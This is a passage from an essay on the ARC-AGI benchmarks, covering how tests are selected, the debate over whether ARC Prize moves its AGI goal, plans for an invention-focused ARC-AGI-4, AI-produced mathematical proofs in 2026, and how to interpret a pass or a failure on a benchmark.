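A series like this shows where AI still fails at tasks people find easy, but not how large that gap is. Suppose people find 1,000 kinds of task easy, and the best AI fails 400 of them one year, 200 the next and 50 the year after. If designers draw each year's test from the current failures, the best AI will score near zero on every new test, even though the gap has shrunk by seven-eighths. The score of less than 1 per cent at the launch of version 3 partly resulted from this selection.

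How long each version lasts is more informative. Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 about 16 months, and version 3 less than six months, at least with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. The versions differ in difficulty and in how much effort companies put into them, so these figures are better evidence that the times are getting shorter than of how fast they are shrinking.

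The two strategies work best together, adding new tests to find weaknesses and keeping old ones so that scores stay comparable over time. ARC Prize partly does this already, since it still runs new models on version 2.

### Whether the goal has moved

Critics can complain that ARC Prize changes its standard for AGI whenever a machine meets it. When the foundation presented version 3 of its test, it wrote that we can declare AGI once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Semafor wrote that the test would signal when AGI arrives. Within months, Astra had matched people at the test's games, but the foundation declined to call it AGI.

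ARC Prize replies that, at the launch, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and the games cover only a small part of that range. Unlike most of life, they have fixed mechanics and a definite way to win. On this account, ARC Prize has changed its test but not its definition.

That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't give the foundation a clear point at which to say that AI has reached general intelligence. Chollet would wait until nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and designers can always keep looking for one. The foundation could fix this by committing in advance to accept the result of a limited search. For example, it could give 50 designers six months to find a task that most adults can do and the best AI can't.

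Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who profits from it, who certifies the results, whether outsiders can check them, and who may revise the threshold. ARC Prize designs its tests, verifies the official scores and decides when to replace the tests. This is less worrying than a company grading its own model, but the public still depends on one organisation to judge when a test is finished.

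### Invention as the next test

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only applying known ones. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

Invention is hard to score because a test measures rediscovery if its designer already knows the answer. One solution is to set problems where anyone can measure a result but nobody knows the best one, such as building the strongest possible bridge from 30 blocks. A program could still do well by trying a million bridges, so the test would also have to count attempts, as version 3 counts moves. The score would then combine invention with learning from little experience, and testers would again have to separate the two.

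The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that AI can already do part of this. Port describes two of them in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. In September, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. A few mathematicians coordinated them but contributed no expert ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more collaborative. Levent Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, and over about six weeks Claude came up with several surprising, crucial steps.

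Накануне.RU's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) adds a case from geometry. With very little human help, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proved that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it, as Hugo Hadwiger had conjectured in 1957. (A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two of its corners.)

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks such results show that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The word "exhaustively" understates the originality of the Riemann proof, in which the surprising steps mattered more than the thoroughness. Finding a new way to prove a conjecture that has already been stated is a kind of invention, and people give mathematicians their highest honours for it.

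There is much less evidence that AI can choose which problems to work on. Накануне.RU quotes Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who says that AI has so far solved only problems that people posed, and that nobody knows whether it can pose its own. It must already do so on a small scale, since a long proof requires deciding which intermediate statements are worth proving. But the ability to ask a question that occupies other mathematicians for a century is harder to recognise, because no proof checker can confirm that a question is good. ARC-AGI-4 will add little to the evidence from proofs unless it includes problems that the solver has to find for itself.

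The proofs provide little evidence about few-shot learning. The Navier–Stokes effort took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, and drew on everything the models had learned from mathematical texts. Alberto noted in July that GPT-5.6 did badly at the version 3 games while it was already working on unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The harness accounted for only part of its poor performance on the games.

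### Reading a pass and a failure

How strongly a test result counts for or against general intelligence depends on how often general and narrow systems would each get that result. Suppose nine in ten generally intelligent systems would pass a certain test, and so would three in ten narrow ones. A pass then triples the odds that a system is generally intelligent, and a failure divides them by seven. Now suppose that poor test software causes half of the general systems that should have passed to fail, but none of the narrow ones. A pass then raises the odds by only half, and a failure lowers them by about a fifth.

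Passing or failing a benchmark can mean little. A small network that does only grid puzzles solved about three-quarters of the public evaluation set in version 1 of ARC-AGI. On version 3, better memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6's initial score on the public games.

Passing the test supports the conclusion that a system, with its particular preparation and software, can learn similar tasks from the same amount of experience. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because a system that finished all 55 semi-private games might still fail one new game in 19, assuming the 55 were a random sample of such games. Conclusions about other kinds of task need separate evidence.

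Failing a task is evidence of weak few-shot learning only if the tester supplied the other abilities the task needs or showed that the system's were good enough. But whatever the cause of the failure, if a system has its usual tools and memory and still can't do something most people find easy, it can't do everything people can, however many other tests it passes.
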